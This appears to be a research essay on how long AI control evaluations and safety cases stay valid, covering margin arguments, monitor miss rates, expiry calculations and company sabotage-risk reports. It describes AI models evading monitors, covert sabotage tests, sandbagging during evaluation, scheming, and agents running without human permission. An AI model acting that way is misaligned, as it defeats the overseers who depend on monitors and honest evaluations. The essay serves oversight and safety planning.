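Measuring shared errors usually requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower bound that doesn't. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept the whole pair share an error. Suppose two models are given 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the method proves a shared error rate of at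 least 6 per cent, although the real rate is 10 per cent.

A low result proves little, just as it does with attacks on a monitor. Two models that never contradict themselves get a lower bound of zero, even if they confidently make the same mistakes.

### How fast models are improving

The faster attackers improve, the sooner a measured miss rate stops being useful. Some new evidence on how fast they improve comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of its models' log-perplexity at the end of this stage. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it falls as predictions improve.

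*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the models' training data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that attackers are improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*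 (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the record shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models improved greatly in the almost three years between them.

The sudden change may also reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should slow again once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

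Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures of capability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

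Two capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's record. METR has since hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site. It therefore seems more reasonable to plan for a doubling in the pace of progress than for a sevenfold increase, though nobody has measured how fast models are getting better at evading monitors.

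The old monitor in the earlier example lost its lead once the attacker had gained 133 points of general ability. This takes 16 months if attackers gain 100 points a year, 8 months if they gain 200, and about 10 weeks if they gain 700. An expiry date based on last year's pace could therefore be much too late.

The test also uses some of this time. Suppose a red team needs two months to search for attacks and run fresh trials, using the best model available when it starts. After the test, the company has six months left at the doubled pace before the monitor's catch rate falls to 50 per cent, and less than two weeks at the sevenfold pace.

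## Carrying a result forward to more capable models

A company that replaces its model every few months may not have time for a full control evaluation of each one. If its red team attacks better than the current model does, the company can argue that the result also covers later models, until one of them attacks as well as the red team did. Engineers use the same margin argument when they open a bridge to 30-tonne lorries after it holds 40 tonnes in a test, knowing that lorries may get heavier. But a model, unlike a lorry, may look for weak points in the safeguards.

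### The premises of the argument

The margin argument has five premises:

1. The test attacker reached at least sophistication s.
2. The monitor's miss rate against the test attacker was acceptable.
3. Later models stay below s.
4. The monitor, the model's access and the tasks stay the same.
5. The test attacker did not overlook a cheaper kind of attack, meaning one that works better and needs no more than sophistication s.

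The conclusion is that V(t, M) ≤ v for every later model of sophistication t, where v is the highest acceptable miss rate. Because V never falls as sophistication rises, showing that V(s, M) ≤ v is enough. The test gives only a lower bound on V(s, M), so the company has to assume that the red team missed nothing important.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The attacker reached at least s | a lower bound on the attacker's ability |
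| The miss rate was acceptable | fresh trials of the best attacks |
| Later models stay below s | an upper bound on those models' ability |
| The setup stays the same | records of every change |
| No cheaper attack was overlooked | an upper bound on V(s, M) |

A lower bound is enough for the claim about the red team. If the team found hard planted weaknesses, it was at least that capable, and any further ability makes the margin larger than the company thinks. The claims about later models and overlooked attacks need upper bounds, so the company has to support them with outside evidence, such as the trend in model abilities or the failure of several dissimilar red teams.

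These two claims also fail in different ways. Later models catch up with the red team over months, and the company can estimate when. An overlooked attack invalidates the argument as soon as someone finds it, and may mean that the monitor was never good enough even for the current model.

Doubts about the premises add up. Suppose a company gives the five premises probabilities of 95, 95, 80, 90 and 70 per cent. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 45 per cent. If they are not, it could be as low as 30 per cent, because their chances of being false add up to 70 per cent and no two premises might be false at the same time. The monitor could still be adequate if a premise is false, so both figures are lower bounds on the chance that the conclusion is true.

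### How long a lead lasts

If evaluators can rate the test attacker and the model on one scale, like chess players, they can estimate how long the result will last:

months left = (test attacker's rating − model's rating) ÷ points gained per month.

Suppose the test attacker is rated 1,500 and the model 1,350, and models gain 15 points a month. The attacker leads by 150 points, so the result holds for 10 months. But the model's rating may be too low, because evaluators elicited its abilities poorly or the model was sandbagging. If its true rating could be 1,450, the result can be relied on for only about 3 months.

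| Model's true rating | 15 points a month | 30 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1,400 | 6.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 1,450 | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |

A cautious company would use the lowest plausible rating for the red team, the highest plausible rating for the model and the fastest plausible pace. If those values are 1,470, 1,450 and double the earlier pace, the red team's lead is 20 points and lasts about three weeks. The company could report ten months or three weeks from the same test, so the inputs matter as much as the date.

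Models also improve in steps. If a release comes every four months and each is 60 points stronger than the last, their ratings will be 1,410, 1,470 and 1,530. The result covers the first two releases but not the third, so the company needs a new test before the third arrives. If the first release instead adds 160 points, the result covers no new release. It therefore makes sense to state the limit as a rating as well as a date. The company should also count from the day its own staff start using a model, since it may never release the model to the public.

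A rating mostly describes skill, which is only one part of sophistication. Suppose the red team's lead in skill will last ten months, but its attacks used at most 50 million tokens each. If the company plans to raise the model's limit from 20 million to 100 million tokens in four months, the model will be able to put in more effort than the red team did. The argument therefore holds for only four months, unless the company can show that the extra tokens wouldn't help.

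If a company uses its best model as the only attacker, the result has no margin in skill to cover more capable models. The company can add some margin in access and knowledge by letting the model practice against the monitor or giving it information it would lack in real use. But a later model with more skill might not need that practice or information.

Testing attackers of several strengths gives earlier warning. Suppose the best miss rates against attackers rated 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500 are 2, 4 and 8 per cent, and the company will accept 10 per cent. If the rate keeps doubling every 100 points, it will reach 10 per cent at about 1,532, two months after models reach 1,500. The company can reasonably treat such a steep rise as a reason to test again sooner. It shouldn't use the calculation to extend the result to 1,532, because each measured rate is only a lower bound and the true rates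 may already be above 10 per cent.

### The scope of Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the report was practice for a future obligation under the company's safety policy. The case was broader than a margin argument about a monitor because it relied on the model's limited abilities and apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, as well as on monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that weakening any of these could raise the risk substantially.

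Anthropic also explained when the conclusion would apply to later models. Small changes in training can alter a model's goals, so the company did not assume that a similar model would be as safe. It listed circumstances that would put the conclusion in doubt until someone investigated further. Most of these circumstances correspond to premises of the margin argument.

| What might change | Examples of circumstances that would put the conclusion in doubt |
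|---|---|
| Later models' ability | A new model's reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress. Its developers use five times as much reinforcement learning. A model has less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test. |
| The setup | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model is doing in a risky setting. Models do nearly all the work in a critical safety function, and no expert reviews it closely. |
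| Overlooked attacks | A model not much more capable than Opus 4 turns out to be able to insert a working backdoor. Researchers show that such a model could get past every audit method. |

Under these conditions, the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic collected evidence for the report up to 20 August and published it on 28 October, after both of these newer models had been released. METR agreed that the risk was low for Opus 4 and the other models in scope. For Opus 4.1, METR relied partly on information that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

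METR could agree more easily about later models because the agreement covered only three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. If progress has since doubled in speed, models now improve by that much in six weeks.

The condition on failure rates is looser than it sounds. If Opus 4 failed a sabotage test 98 per cent of the time, a later model would have to fail less than 49 per cent of the time to meet the condition, so its success rate could first rise from 2 to 51 per cent. The limit on general progress would probably take effect before then. Still, limiting the success rate would be more useful here than limiting the failure rate, especially as Anthropic was not highly confident that it had elicited Opus 4's full ability on these tests.

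### The search for an upper limit on ability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It said it did not want compliance with its policy to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". A more capable model therefore gets a new report even if Anthropic thinks it is still below the dangerous level, but Anthropic still has to make some claims in that report about what the model can't do.

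In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it only "mostly" agreed that this would hold for other near-future models. METR considered the report's main weakness to be its very limited evidence for an upper bound on what the model could do by itself. That evidence came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. In a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR gave the number surveyed as 16 and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. By then, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were too easy to be informative.

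METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to start using a model doesn't yet have this evidence.

Since the pilot report, models had become better at covert sabotage, the ability most relevant to a monitor. SHADE-Arena tests this by having a model complete a harmful side task along with its assigned work without getting caught. Opus 4 did badly, and when it could reason at length it kept mentioning the side task. Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at such tasks. Anthropic gave the model a private scratchpad for the test and described its score as roughly an upper bound on how well it could do. METR expected that further training could raise the score, so the figure may have been too low as an upper bound. It may also have overstated the model's performance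 on the test, because Anthropic had told METR privately that the experiments had faults and that the true score was probably lower than reported.

In April 2026, a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview kept the rating at very low but put the risk higher than for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged errors that it thought were harmless at this level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

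By June, METR's own tests could no longer set an upper bound. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. The results were consistent with progress at roughly the usual pace, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate weeks-long research projects. That judgement depends partly on the trend continuing, so it is weaker support for a margin argument than a set of tasks the model clearly could not do.

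### When the monitor has already failed a stronger attacker

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a human tester got past one company's monitors, which METR judged would be very hard for current models.

This argument differs from the one with five premises, in which the monitor copes with a strong attacker and the company concludes that it will cope with weaker ones. Here the monitor has failed, and the company is relying entirely on its models being less capable than the tester. It doesn't know how much less capable they need to be, because the tester may have used more skill than necessary, and a model well below the tester's level might still succeed.

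Suppose the tester is rated 1,500 and the model 1,350. If the monitor would also fail against an attacker rated 1,400, the company's margin is 50 points rather than 150. To find out, the company would have to test weaker attackers, for instance by giving new testers less time or information until they stopped succeeding. The result would still depend on how well those testers searched for attacks.

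METR judged that AI agents inside companies plausibly had the means and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation or made it robust to a determined shutdown. It expected more robust operations to become substantially more plausible within months.

### How the rating rose in August 2026

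Anthropic's next full report, published on 14 August 2026, described the risks as of 15 July. It raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

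An expiry calculation would not have predicted this change, because it is based on the growth of abilities and the incidents were new evidence about how the models behave. The labels also have no numbers, so readers can't tell how much of the margin the incidents used up. In the pilot report, Anthropic had explained that it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

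Anthropic listed several ways the August assessment could be wrong. Its models might be better at covert action than it believed, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Either would undermine a margin argument, because underestimating a model makes the lead look longer than it is, and a sudden change would break the steady pace the calculation depends on.

METR again agreed with the overall rating, but its reasons matter more for later models than its verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low mainly because their abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public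 version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

| Report | Anthropic's rating | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | very low | agreed, including for other models within the scope |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | very low | agreed, but only mostly for other models |
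| August 2026, Mythos 5 and Model 2 | low | agreed as a best guess, mainly because of limited abilities |

If the risk is low mainly because the model's ability is limited, that reason gets weaker with each more capable model. The company then has to improve its monitoring, or its evidence about the model's goals, before those limits disappear. If its methods also can't detect a higher risk, it could rate the risk "low" again in its next report after the safety margin is gone.

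METR had much better access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But even with this information, almost four months later, it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A company that relies on its models staying below s needs to know where they are relative to s before it uses them, so it should set its own limit well below s.

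### Safety cases without an end date

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the best humans. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. This argument relies on the model's inability to cause severe harm rather than on control measures, but both kinds of argument weaken as models improve.

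*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months checking the safety case. It recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case remains valid and why. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level of ability. This is a margin argument, and it depends on the distance between the two levels and on how much models improve between tests.

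The reviewers' more basic concern is that the developer is trying to build many of the abilities that would undermine the safety case. Understanding its situation makes a model more useful, and so do some of the skills that underlie stealth. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

They also questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single change that nobody was trying to hide passed the ordinary controls of an organisation that could do a lot of damage quickly.

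These examples only partly support the objection. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Both cases were also accidents, so they aren't evidence of how often a deliberate attack would succeed. But the CrowdStrike case is evidence that harm can be severe even when everyone notices it within hours. In a control evaluation, a red team that tested only long, carefully hidden projects may therefore have overlooked an easier attack, in which one bad change causes the harm before a reviewer sees it.

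### A claim that lasts three months

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of a safety claim with a time limit. A fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, wants an AI coding agent to write some of its product code, but the agent might be scheming. RobotCorp's safety case could include DeepMind's as a component. RobotCorp's claim lasts for three months, or until the configuration changes if that happens sooner.

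The model's abilities could grow even within three months, which Barrett and colleagues treat as one of three challenges about timing. At 15 points a month, models gain 45 points in that time. If the pace doubled to 30 points a month, they would gain 90, so RobotCorp would need a lead of at least 90 points on the first day to allow for this.

The delay between detecting a problem and responding to it is another challenge. Even if the monitor has a low miss rate, it may flag bad code on Monday and nobody may read the flag until Friday, when the code may already be running in a robot.

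The remaining challenge is that code the agent wrote in January stays in use in customers' robots even if the claim expires in March. If a better monitor finds sabotage in that code in June, RobotCorp has to recall or update the robots. A company in this position needs one time limit for using the model and another, probably much longer, for monitoring what the model produced.

A customer like RobotCorp also can't easily check the premises, because it didn't build the model and may not know how much an update has changed it. Barrett and colleagues note that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but frontier developers don't currently provide one. Without this information, it is sensible to treat every update as a change of configuration and let the claim lapse. The case is fictional and the researchers tested it by playing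 the roles themselves, so it shows how such a claim would work but not whether a real company would keep to it.

### Rules on margins and re-testing

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, tests that failed to elicit everything the model could do, and safeguards that someone gets around. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Signatories must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and update their report if something seriously undermines it. They must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some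 exceptions.

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Such an interval is short enough only if models gain fewer points during it than the lead at the start. Over six months, models gain 90 points at a pace of 15 points a month and 180 points at a pace of 30, so a lead of 150 points is enough at the slower pace but not at the faster one. If the lead is really 50 points, even a three-month interval is barely short enough at the slower pace, with a gain of 45 points, and too long at the faster one, with a gain of 90.

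Delays in outside review also use up some of the margin. METR published its two reviews of the August report 97 and 113 days after the date the report covered. At 15 points a month, models would have gained 48 and 56 points in that time. The company may learn of a change much sooner than outsiders who depend on the reviews. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the current standard of assessing one model at its public release. Periodic assessments can also include models that the company uses only internally.

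A fixed date also misses changes that happen between tests, so a company can add a list of events that end the claim early. For the monitor in the earlier example, the claim might read: "This result covers models rated below 1,450, with the monitor, tools and token limits used in the test, until 1 June. It lapses earlier if a new model exceeds that rating, if we change any part of the setup, or if anyone finds an equally or less sophisticated attack that the monitor misses more than 10 per cent of the time." The limit of 1,450 leaves 50 points for errors in the ratings.

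The new test has to start well before the claim expires. If the test takes two months and the cautious estimate is that the current result holds for 3.3 months, the company has nearly six weeks before it must start. It should also decide in advance what to do if the new test runs late. It could keep using the older model, or give the new one only work that people check in full. Otherwise it will have to choose when the new model is ready and staff are waiting to use it.
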